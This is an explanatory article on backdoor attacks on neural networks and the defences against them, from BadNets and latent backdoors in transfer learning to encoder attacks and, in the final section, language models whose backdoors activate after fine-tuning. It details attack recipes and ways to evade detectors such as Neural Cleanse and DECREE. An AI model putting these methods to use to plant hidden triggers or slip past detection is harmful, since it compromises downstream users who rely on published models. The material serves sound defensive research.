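# Latent, invisible and distributed backdoor attacks on neural networks

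## How backdoors work and how defenders look for them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the model during training and that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. For example, an attacker might train a traffic-sign classifier with a small sticker as the trigger and "speed limit" as the target class, the output the attacker wants for every input that carries the trigger. In Wang's slides for *Neural Cleanse*, such a classifier labels a stop sign, a yield sign and a do-not-enter sign as speed limits when they carry the trigger. It identifies all three correctly without the trigger, so a user who tests it on ordinary photographs has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

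Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a small alteration, computed for one particular image, that makes a normally trained model get that image wrong. The same alteration usually fails on other images. A backdoor requires someone to tamper with the training, but the attacker can then choose the trigger freely and use it on any image.

### The basic attack and its two measures

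*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the basic method that later attacks build on. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, changes their labels to the target class, and adds these poisoned samples to the training set. Training then runs as usual. The trigger is the one feature that all the poisoned samples share, and it predicts their label perfectly, so the network learns to respond to it alongside everything it learns from the clean images.

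Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of victim: a user who pays an outside party to train a model, and a user who downloads a trained one. Either may check the model's accuracy on held-out images, but none of those images carries the trigger, so the check cannot expose the backdoor. Two networks side by side could produce both the normal and the backdoored behaviour. One would classify the image, the other would detect the trigger, and a final layer would let the second overrule the first. The attacker must keep the architecture the user ordered, but training on poisoned samples finds weights that let that single network do both jobs.

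On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, one bright pixel in a corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The network gave the attacker's label to all but at most 0.09% of the triggered images, and its error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

Their traffic-sign experiment used a detector with three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and triggers the size of a Post-it note. The attack targeted only stop signs, whereas Wang's illustration targets every sign. The model labelled 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the model labelled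 it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% in the three backdoored models, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But in the bomb model, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately.

Two numbers describe any such attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) use the same definition in *SoK*. Suppose a test set has 1,000 signs, 200 of which are speed limits. The backdoored model classifies 960 of the signs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. When the trigger is added to the 800 other signs, the model labels 776 of them as speed limits, so the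 attack success rate is 776/800, or 97%.

The second count excludes the 200 real speed-limit signs because a model with no backdoor would also label them as speed limits. If such a model misread 8 of the 800 stickered signs as speed limits, it would score 1%. Including the 200 real signs, if the model labeled them all correctly, would raise its score to 208/1,000, or 20.8%.

### How one model reaches many users

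Few organisations have the data and computing power to train a large image model from scratch, so most build on a model someone else has published. In this process, called transfer learning, the published model is the teacher and the model the user makes from it is the student. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a teacher with $N$ layers. The user copies the first $N-1$ layers and adds a new final layer with an output for each of the student's classes. The user then freezes the first $K$ layers, leaving their weights unchanged, and trains the remaining $N-K$ on local data. Publishers often say which $K$ to use. Google and Facebook recommended $K = N-1$ in their tutorials, so that only the new final layer is trained.

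Freezing saves data and computing time because the early layers already extract features that are useful for many tasks. But the student also keeps whatever the teacher's trainer put into those layers. Gu and colleagues tested this by turning a backdoored network for American traffic signs into one for Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three layers after them on clean Swedish images. The student's accuracy on clean signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a student made from a clean teacher. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean teacher's student. The neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the American network still did so in the Swedish one.

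That attack lowered accuracy but did not steer the student towards any chosen class, because retraining had replaced the layers that tied the trigger to a label. The latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the trigger to features in the frozen layers, before the target class exists in the teacher.

Federated learning shares the training itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for data such as photographs and typed text that people would rather keep on their phones. In each round a server sends the current model to a number of participants. Each participant trains it for a while on local data and sends back the new weights, and the server averages what it receives:

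$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of weights that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all participants, so each participant's influence is proportional to the amount of data it holds.

As an illustration, three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples all take part in one round, and one weight in the shared model starts at 0.50. After local training, the participants return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55 for that weight. The server weights these by data share and computes 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. If the first participant is malicious and returns 1.60 instead, the average becomes 0.61. Raising that participant's value by 1 raises the shared weight by only 0.1 because the participant holds a tenth of the data.

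Averaging therefore dilutes a malicious update, so an attacker has to exaggerate it, keep sending poisoned updates round after round, or recruit accomplices. Averaging does not prevent the attack, however, because the formula does not check the updates it combines. McMahan and colleagues explicitly left corrupted updates to later work. Every participant receives the combined model, so a backdoor that survives the averaging reaches all of them.

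### Searching and repairing the model

In 2018 and 2019, researchers published four defences that have since become standard tests for new attacks. Which one a defender chooses depends largely on what they can access.

| Test | What it examines | What the defender needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | the trained model | the model's weights, clean labelled images, computing time | suspect classes and a reconstructed trigger |
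| Fine-pruning | the trained model | the model's weights, clean labelled images, some capacity for training | a repaired model, but no verdict |
| Activation clustering | the training set | the full training set, poisoned samples included, and a network trained on it | a list of suspect samples |
| STRIP | each input during use | the model's output probabilities and a few clean images | a verdict on each input |

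*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, performs trigger inversion, a search for the smallest change that sends every input to one class. They reason that turning any traffic sign into a yield sign requires changing a large part of the image in a clean model, whereas in a backdoored model a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough to move any image into the target class. The defender can look for such a patch without knowing what the trigger looks like.

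The search describes a candidate trigger by two things, a pattern $\Delta$ of colours and a mask $m$ that holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

so the pattern replaces the pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. For each label $y_t$ in turn, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

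over a set of clean images. The function $f$ is the model, and the loss $\ell$ is large as long as the model gives some label other than $y_t$. The term $|m|$ adds up the mask values and so measures the size of the trigger. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much size counts; Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate still works on more than 99% of the images.

This yields one trigger size per label, and the remaining question is whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues take the median of the sizes, then the median of all distances from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and compute for each label

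$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Defenders flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose a model has seven labels, with trigger sizes 16, 80, 85, 90, 94, 100 and 106. The median size is 90. The distances from it are 74, 10, 5, 0, 4, 10 and 16, and their median is 10. A label's index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times that median distance, or 14.826. The first label has an index of about 5.0 and the label with the largest trigger has about 1.1, so only the first is flagged.

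The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models tested and below 2 for clean versions of the same models. For a traffic-sign model, the reconstructed trigger was in the same corner as the real one and almost the same size (14.7 against 16 pixels). For two face-recognition models whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the search found a much smaller trigger in a different place that also worked.

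Wang and colleagues equate an index above 2 with a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier, assuming a normal distribution. *BELT* (2023) overstates this as a 95% likelihood that the model has a backdoor. Under the same assumption, about 2.3% of the labels in a clean model would lie that far below the median by chance, so a clean model with ten labels would raise a false alarm about one time in five. A clean model with 1,283 labels would have about 29 such labels. Wang and colleagues flagged 23 clean labels, along with the backdoored one, in a face-recognition model of that size.

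The search has other weak points, which all come from looking for a small shortcut that works on every image. Gao, Xu and colleagues note in *STRIP* (2019) that large triggers can evade it, and that an attacker can also evade it by giving a large share of the labels a trigger each, because small sizes are then no longer unusual. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search sometimes finds a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such pattern looked like an aeroplane. The search can also get stuck and miss the plain patches it was designed to find. Researchers still use it, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pretrained image encoders, includes Neural Cleanse with the same MAD rule among its tests.

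Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. Gu and colleagues had noticed that some neurons in their backdoored sign detector were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on this observation. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a set limit. The defender then briefly trains the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

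Neither pruning nor further training is sufficient alone. Further training barely changes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, because training adjusts only weights that contributed to the output. In a speech-recognition model, further training alone reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning followed by further training reduced it to 2%. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Liu and colleagues built an attack in which the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task and the idle neurons serve as decoys. Pruning removed the decoys without disabling the backdoor. But because clean inputs now activated the backdoor neurons, further training could change them, and the combined defence reduced the attack's success rate on the speech model to 0%.

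Fine-pruning worked less well against a traffic-sign attack in which any wrong answer counted as a success, lowering the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign model, the model's accuracy dropped rapidly. Since fine-pruning doesn't show whether a model had a backdoor, a defender may lose accuracy on a model that never had one.

### Sorting the training data and screening inputs

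A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned samples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons. The network recognises a stop sign plus a sticker in the first and a speed limit in the second. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer.

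The method trains a network on the suspect data, feeds the same data through it again and stores the activations of that layer for each sample. It then takes one label at a time, compresses the activations to about ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even on clean data, so a second step checks whether either cluster is poisoned. The quickest check compares their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually split 15 to 85, whereas clean classes split more evenly, or 30 to 70 at worst. The most reliable check leaves one cluster out, trains a new network on the rest and sees how that network labels the omitted samples. For example, among images labelled as speed limits, the new network classifies the legitimate ones as speed limits but the poisoned ones as stop signs.

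With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned samples from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. Unlike the other three, this method needs no trusted data. It does require poisoned samples to produce different hidden-layer activations from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the two sets of activations do not separate well.

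STRIP waits until the model is in use and turns the trigger's strength against it. Gao and colleagues start from the fact that a good trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Blend a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's answers vary with the mixture. Blend an 8 that carries the trigger with the same four digits, and the answer is the target class each time. So for every incoming image STRIP makes $N$ blends with randomly drawn clean images and computes the average entropy of the model's outputs,

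$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. The value is zero when the model is certain about every blend, and about 3.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. A low value marks the input as suspect. The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, by deciding what share of false alarms is tolerable.

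At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign experiments. It missed 1.85% on MNIST with a small square trigger, although the paper's text states less than 1%. The reason may be that STRIP's formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend rather than agreement between its answers. A digit classifier tends to have low uncertainty even on clean blends (0.2 on average, against about 1 on CIFAR-10), which leaves less room for a threshold between clean and triggered images. STRIP works well against large triggers, which Neural Cleanse has trouble detecting, but is weak against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built one that succeeded on 98.2% of images from the chosen classes and on fewer than 20% from others, and they concede that a defender without examples of triggered inputs would probably fail to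 catch it.

### Data, model and updates

A defender can inspect data, models or updates, but rarely has access to all three. A company that gathers its own training images can cluster them, and anyone who operates a model can screen its inputs. A user who downloads a teacher model has only the model, because an attacker is very unlikely to supply the poisoned samples with it, as Gao and colleagues observe. In federated learning, the server never sees the participants' data, but it can filter out updates that look unusual and examine the combined model. Lian and colleagues still used Neural Cleanse as a server-side repair in 2026.

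Each of the newer attacks evades a different kind of inspection. A latent backdoor evades a search of the published model's labels because its target class is not yet among them. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) shows how to hide the trigger in the lowest bits of an image, where a person looking through the data will not notice it. In federated learning, attackers can split one trigger among several participants so that no single update contains the whole trigger.

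## A backdoor hidden in a pretrained model before its target class exists

An attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher model cannot rely on tying the trigger to one of its outputs, because users replace the output layer when they make a student. Often the teacher does not include the attacker's target class at all. The attacker could attack the finished student instead, but would then need access to another organisation's model in the short time between its training and deployment.

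Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of *Regula Sub-rosa*, get around this with an incomplete backdoor that the user's own training completes. Their slides illustrate it with a joke about their own department, which plans to install face recognition built from a Google teacher model that recognises celebrities. A doctoral candidate wants the system to mistake them for their thesis adviser so that they can "approve" their own thesis. The adviser is not a celebrity, so the teacher has no output for that face. The candidate therefore plants a backdoor in the teacher that links a trigger to the adviser's facial features. When the department adds its staff to the student model, the adviser's face gets a label and the trigger starts to work.

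### Tying the trigger to features

The attacker ties the trigger to the target's features in a layer that users will freeze. Features here are simply the numbers that one layer passes on to the next, and $K_t$ is the number of the layer the attacker chooses. Yao and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The attacker gives the teacher a temporary final layer that includes the target class $y_t$, and retrains it on two sets of images. One set, $X_{y_t}$, shows the target. The other, $X_{\backslash y_t}$, shows different examples of the same kind, such as other people's faces.
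2. The attacker computes a trigger that makes any image look like the target at layer $K_t$.
3. The attacker adjusts the teacher's weights to strengthen this effect.
4. The attacker puts the original final layer back, so that the teacher again has only its old classes.
5. The attacker publishes the teacher and recommends freezing at least the first $K_t$ layers.

The second step uses the same formula for a triggered image, $A(x, m, \Delta)$, as Neural Cleanse. The attacker fixes the mask $m$ in advance, as a square in the bottom right corner, and searches only for the pattern $\Delta$:

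$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta} \sum_{x}\sum_{x_t} D\big(h_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta)),\, h_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ denotes the features that the teacher, with weights $\theta$, computes for image $x$ at layer $K_t$. $D$ measures the distance between two images' features; Yao and colleagues use the mean squared error. The double sum pairs every image $x$ from the two sets, with the trigger added, with every clean image $x_t$ of the target. The best pattern, $\Delta^{*}$, minimizes the total distance over these pairs. No label appears in the formula, and the weights do not change at this stage.

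A pattern alone rarely closes the gap, so the third step trains the network to close it. The attacker first summarises the target's features in a single point $\phi_\theta$, the one with the smallest total distance to the features of all target images. With the mean squared error, that point is their average. Training then minimises, for each image $x$ with its correct label $y$,

$$J(\theta; x, y) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \, D\big(h_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta^{*})),\, \phi_\theta\big)$$

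The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image, for which the teacher's output is $F_\theta(x)$. The second measures how far the features of the same image, with the trigger added, are from the target's average features. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the first term, the network could minimize the second by giving every image the same features, which would make it useless as a classifier.

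Suppose that layer $K_t$ outputs two numbers and that its outputs for the target's images average (2, 0). Another person's photograph gives (0, 2), which has a mean squared error of 4 from that average. Adding the best trigger to the photograph might change the output to (1, 1), which reduces the error to 1. Adjusting the weights might then bring the output with the trigger to (1.9, 0.1), with an error of 0.01, while the output without the trigger stays near (0, 2).

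The attack needs a computed trigger pattern. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns on traffic signs, none reached a success rate of 20%. They attribute this to the third step, which converges more easily when the trigger already brings the model's internal representation of an input closer to that of the target class.

Restoring the old final layer hides the target class from anyone who lists the teacher's outputs, but it does not undo the changes to the inner layers. A teacher whose inner layers have adapted to irises, for instance, might then recognise celebrities less well, and a careful user could test for that. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on the students.

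### When a student inherits the backdoor

Yao and colleagues explain the attack's success with a lemma. If the user freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and the student's labels include the target class, the latent backdoor becomes active with high probability. The frozen layers turn a triggered image and a genuine image of the target into nearly the same features. The later layers receive only these features, so they will treat the two images alike no matter how the user trains the student. A student that recognises the target will therefore also classify the triggered image as the target.

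The argument holds only if the student classifies well. If it confuses the target with somebody else, it will make the same mistake with triggered images, and the attacker will get the wrong label.

Even when both conditions hold, the lemma's proof does not fully justify its conclusion that triggered images receive the target's label with probability equal to the student's classification accuracy. Similar features guarantee the same label only if the remaining difference between them has little effect on the output of the later layers, and the proof limits neither the difference nor its effect.

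In the experiments, the attack's success rate was sometimes higher than the student's clean accuracy and sometimes lower. A traffic-sign student with a clean accuracy of 85.6% gave the target's label to 100% of triggered images. One likely reason is that the attack moves triggered images towards the average of the target's features, away from the borderline cases that lower clean accuracy. A single handwritten digit may not show the typical features of its class well. When a teacher was poisoned with only one target image, the attack on its digit student succeeded only 46.6% of the time, although the student classified 97.5% of clean digits correctly.

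### Four recognition tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. The trigger covered 4% of the image in each case. They used separate sets of images to poison the teacher, train the student and test the attack.

| Teacher's task → student's task | Target images | $K_t$ / all layers | Success rate | Success rate with one target image | Student's clean accuracy (with a clean teacher) |
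|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | 45 | 3 / 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| German traffic signs → 17 American ones | 50 | 6 / 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Celebrities' faces → faces of 65 other people | 45 | 14 / 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Celebrities' faces → irises of 520 people | 3 | 15 / 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

The attacker never saw the students' training data, which ranged from 3,650 traffic signs to 30,000 digits. Yao and colleagues tested the backdoor by adding the trigger to images from the attacker's own sources. In the digit task, these images showed digits from 0 to 4, while the student was trained only on 5 to 9. The student can only output one of its five labels, so even without a backdoor it would output the target 20% of the time on average. The 96.6% success rate is still a clear success, but the 46.6% from a single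 image is less impressive than it seems. Triggered images from the students' own test sets gave matching success rates.

The single-image results are averages over 20 attempts, or 16 for irises. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak result on digits to the small model, because a larger network has more freedom to adjust its features without harming its normal performance. Models published for transfer learning are usually large, so the face result of 92.4% may be a better guide to practice than the digit result.

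The attack also needs few images of anything other than the target. For faces, it had a 100% success rate with images of eight other people and 83.6% with images of two.

In three tasks, students of backdoored teachers had clean accuracy comparable to that of students from clean teachers, but in face recognition it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, roughly tripling the share of misidentified faces. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call the students' clean accuracy comparable, and their slides say that the attack does not compromise it. When they repeated the face experiment with other choices of $K_t$ and of the number of frozen layers, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 6 percentage points each time. A user would notice the loss only by training a second student from a trustworthy teacher, because an accuracy of 91.8% is not suspicious in itself.

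### Photographs from other sources

In these four tasks, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. A real attacker would have to find pictures elsewhere, and Yao and colleagues tried this in three more tests.

The traffic-sign attack used phone photographs of real American stop signs to poison a teacher trained on German signs. The paper gives the number of photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another. The student, trained on a public collection of American signs, labelled every triggered image a stop sign. With a single photograph, the average success rate was 67.1%.

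In the iris test, the victim trained the student on 160 phone photographs that eight volunteers from the laboratory had taken of their own eyes. The attacker used five images of the target's irises, cropped from portraits found through Google. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with all five images and 77.1% with one.

The last test covered an attacker who wants to be mistaken for a future president and doesn't yet know who that will be. The attacker can prepare triggers for several candidates and wait for the election. Yao and colleagues collected ten low-resolution portraits of each of nine political leaders and trained the student on frames from videos of members of Congress. With a teacher poisoned for one leader, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. The success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three leaders, then declined to 60% for all nine. The student's accuracy on clean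 inputs hardly changed.

Even so, preparing for more candidates can make the attack more likely to succeed. Suppose that exactly one of the nine will win and all have equal chances. An attacker who covers three of them has a one in three chance of including the winner, so the overall chance of success is about 33%. Covering all nine raises it to 60%.

A latent backdoor becomes active only in student models that include its target class, so the number of models one poisoned teacher compromises depends on the target. This limits the claim in the slides that infecting the teacher affects all students. Almost every system for American roads has to recognise stop signs, so a backdoor targeting them could become active in many students, while one targeting a particular professor's face will stay dormant in all but the one or two systems that include that face.

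### Repairing the student

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face-recognition task. Neural Cleanse cannot test the teacher model because the teacher has no label for the target class. On the student model, it reconstructed a trigger that looked very different from the real one. Yao and colleagues suggest that a search running from the input to the final label cannot detect a manipulation that ends at an intermediate layer.

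This explanation is not fully convincing. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that sends nearly every image to one class, and the student has such a patch. It had also correctly flagged two earlier face-recognition models, even though the patches it found were unlike the attacker's. A defender judges a model by its anomaly index, but the account of this test includes only the mismatch between the patches.

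Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, had no appreciable effect on the backdoor in the teacher. In the student, the attack's success rate began to fall only after fine-pruning had removed a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. Blurring the input images disturbs both the carefully computed trigger pattern and the faces. By the time blurring had reduced the success rate to below 20%, clean accuracy was below 65%.

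In the fourth defence, the user retrains more layers than the publisher advises, which removes the condition the lemma depends on. Yao and colleagues poisoned layer 14 of a 16-layer teacher and varied the number of frozen layers. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when the user retrained any layer before the fourteenth, and the slides indicate that retraining the fourteenth itself is enough. The student's training images contain no triggers, so nothing in its training preserves the match between triggered images and the target.

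Retraining more layers, however, takes more data, which users of transfer learning usually lack. When Yao and colleagues unfroze more layers but kept the same training set, the student's accuracy declined. The user also does not know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues suggest that the user run the attack on the downloaded model to find the earliest layer where it works, then retrain from there.

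In the paper's experiments, that layer was always the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer after it. Earlier layers output too many numbers (about 25,000 in the face model) for the optimisation to converge. The paper leaves open whether an attacker with more data and computing power could get it to converge.

*Poison-then-Hide* includes a more recent test of the same defence. It applied the latent backdoor attack to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and then retrained the whole network on aerial photographs in 45 classes. The student gave the target's label to 2.26% of triggered images, about what chance would produce (1/45, or 2.2%). On tissue samples with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, the figure was 57%, but that includes samples that already belonged to the target class. The trigger switched only 1.89% of the samples from the other class.

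Retraining every layer does not stop all attacks of this kind, though. The new attack in *Poison-then-Hide* succeeded on 87% of triggered aerial photographs after full retraining, although the trigger had worked on just 0.01% of them in the published model. The attacker simulates several users' retraining in advance and chooses a trigger that works in all the resulting student models. This approach would also suit language-model backdoors that activate after fine-tuning.

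This attacker has to foresee what data the user will train on. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers switched 45% of images to the target class when the student model also learned from house numbers. When the student model learned from handwritten digits instead, the backdoor switched only 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same.

### Teachers without any classes

Many pretrained models now have no classes. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and the user builds a classifier on top of the encoder. Developers train it by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. OpenAI trained one such encoder, CLIP, on 400 million pictures and their captions.

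In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) applied Yao and colleagues' idea to such models. They note that the original attack could also work here, but the attacker would need a large labelled dataset for the student's task, and even with one the attack was less effective in their tests. Their own attack needs unlabelled images and a single picture of the target, such as a truck. It trains the encoder to give every image containing the trigger the same features as that picture. Two other terms in the loss keep the features of the truck picture and of all clean images close to those from the original encoder.

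Across six combinations of datasets, 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images received the target's label, and clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of its original value. When Jia and colleagues removed the loss term that preserves behaviour on clean images, the success rate fell from 99.73% to 9.09%. The student had become less accurate and misclassified the truck picture, so triggered images received the same wrong label. The attack therefore failed the lemma's second condition, which requires the student to recognise the target.

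Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, show that a label-based search for backdoors depends on which classes the student model has. They poisoned an encoder with a picture of the digit one as the target and built three student classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for the classifier that included this digit, just above the detection threshold of 2, and 1.23 and 1.49 for the two that did not. A defender using this method would have to guess the attacker's target class and train a classifier that includes it before the search could find the backdoor.

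Their alternative, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. The attack makes the features of all triggered images resemble the target's, so they also resemble each other, and DECREE relies on this similarity. Feng and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding the trigger to random images raised their average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

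DECREE therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes all images alike. In the notation used for Neural Cleanse, with $E$ for the encoder and $N$ for the number of images, it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} |m| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\Big(E\big(A(x_p, m, \Delta)\big),\, E\big(A(x_q, m, \Delta)\big)\Big) > 0.99$$

DECREE looks for a patch that makes the encoder give all images similar embeddings, so the defender doesn't have to specify a target label as in Neural Cleanse. It then divides the size of the patch by the largest size possible for an input image and marks the encoder as backdoored if the ratio is below 0.1.

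Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Each search took 15 to 20 seconds. The search also worked with images from outside the encoder's training data.

They tested BadEncoder and a related attack that uses captions, but not the teacher models of Yao and colleagues. The same signal should be present in those teachers, because the second term of the training loss pulls all triggered images towards one point, $\phi_\theta$. A defender would have to look for it at the layer the attacker chose, or check several layers.

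### Ways around the encoder test

An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to make triggered images less similar to each other. Feng and colleagues built such an attack, which raised the ratio to 0.14 and escaped detection. But the success rate on one student's task dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%, because triggered images cannot all resemble the target and still differ much from each other.

Changing the kind of trigger seems to have fewer drawbacks for the attacker. DECREE searches for a small patch, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers spread faintly over the whole image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports ratios of 0.220 and 0.498 for two encoders with a newer backdoor, close to those of clean encoders. DECREE still detected BadEncoder in both types of encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* also uses a faint trigger that covers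 the whole image. DECREE flagged none of its five published models or the five student models made from them. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the students, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

Other recent defences leave the encoder unchanged and check each image at inference time. *DeDe* (2024) trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct an image from its features. If a trigger has given an image of a ship the features of a truck, the decoder will not reproduce the ship, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction exposes the trigger. The method requires neither a clean dataset nor the encoder's training data, but large, detailed images are hard to reconstruct well.

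*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adapting a pretrained image generator, which can already produce natural-looking pictures, and comparing the content of the two pictures instead of their pixels. Against BadEncoder, this caught 93.4% of triggered images, and 84.3% of the images it flagged did carry the trigger. Over seven attacks, the share caught ranged from 75.5% to 98.0%. The task becomes much harder when triggers are rare. When only 1% of the images carried triggers, almost all the defences compared in the paper failed, and *DEFUSE* effectively filtered out only one kind of attack.

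*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks an image for a trigger using only the image and the encoder. It covers the image with more and more blank patches and records how the image's features change. A clean image's features change gradually, whereas a triggered image's features barely change until the patches cover enough of the trigger to disable it, and then they change abruptly. If the recorded features fall into more than one cluster, the method flags the image.

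The detector caught between 83% and 97% of triggered images in five experiments, but it also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. In a batch of 1,000 images, 50 of them triggered, its rates for BadEncoder would produce about 48 correct alarms and 165 false ones. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 4.5%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 65.7%, when Huang and colleagues counted every rejected clean image as an error. This many false alarms may be acceptable at a guarded door, where a person can check the rejected images, but would hardly be acceptable in a car.

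A search for whole-image triggers avoids this drawback because it checks the model once, before anyone uses it. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for versions of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's classes. For each class on a list, the method looks for a faint change to the whole image that makes the model assign unrelated pictures to that class. It flags the model if one class is far easier to reach than the others. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

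Those models had backdoors only in the small network added to adapt CLIP, but Jindal and colleagues report that the method also detects backdoors in the encoder itself. The experiments in *Poison-then-Hide* support this, because an adapted version of the method flagged all five of the attacked CLIP models. Training on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed trigger then reduced the attack's success rate to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. However, the method works only for CLIP, and the defender has to supply a list of classes that includes the attacker's target.

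## Language models whose backdoor appears only after fine-tuning

Users of language models routinely fine-tune them, training a published model further on their own data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) planted backdoors in pretrained language models that still worked after fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), put the backdoor in the lower layers because fine-tuning mostly changed the top ones. In both attacks, fine-tuning was an obstacle to overcome.

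In newer attacks, fine-tuning activates the planted behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built language models that behave normally when published but misbehave once a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The first version of the paper was titled *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), but most of these models do not have a backdoor in the strict sense, because after fine-tuning they misbehave on ordinary prompts without any trigger. One variant misbehaves only when the prompt contains a keyword.

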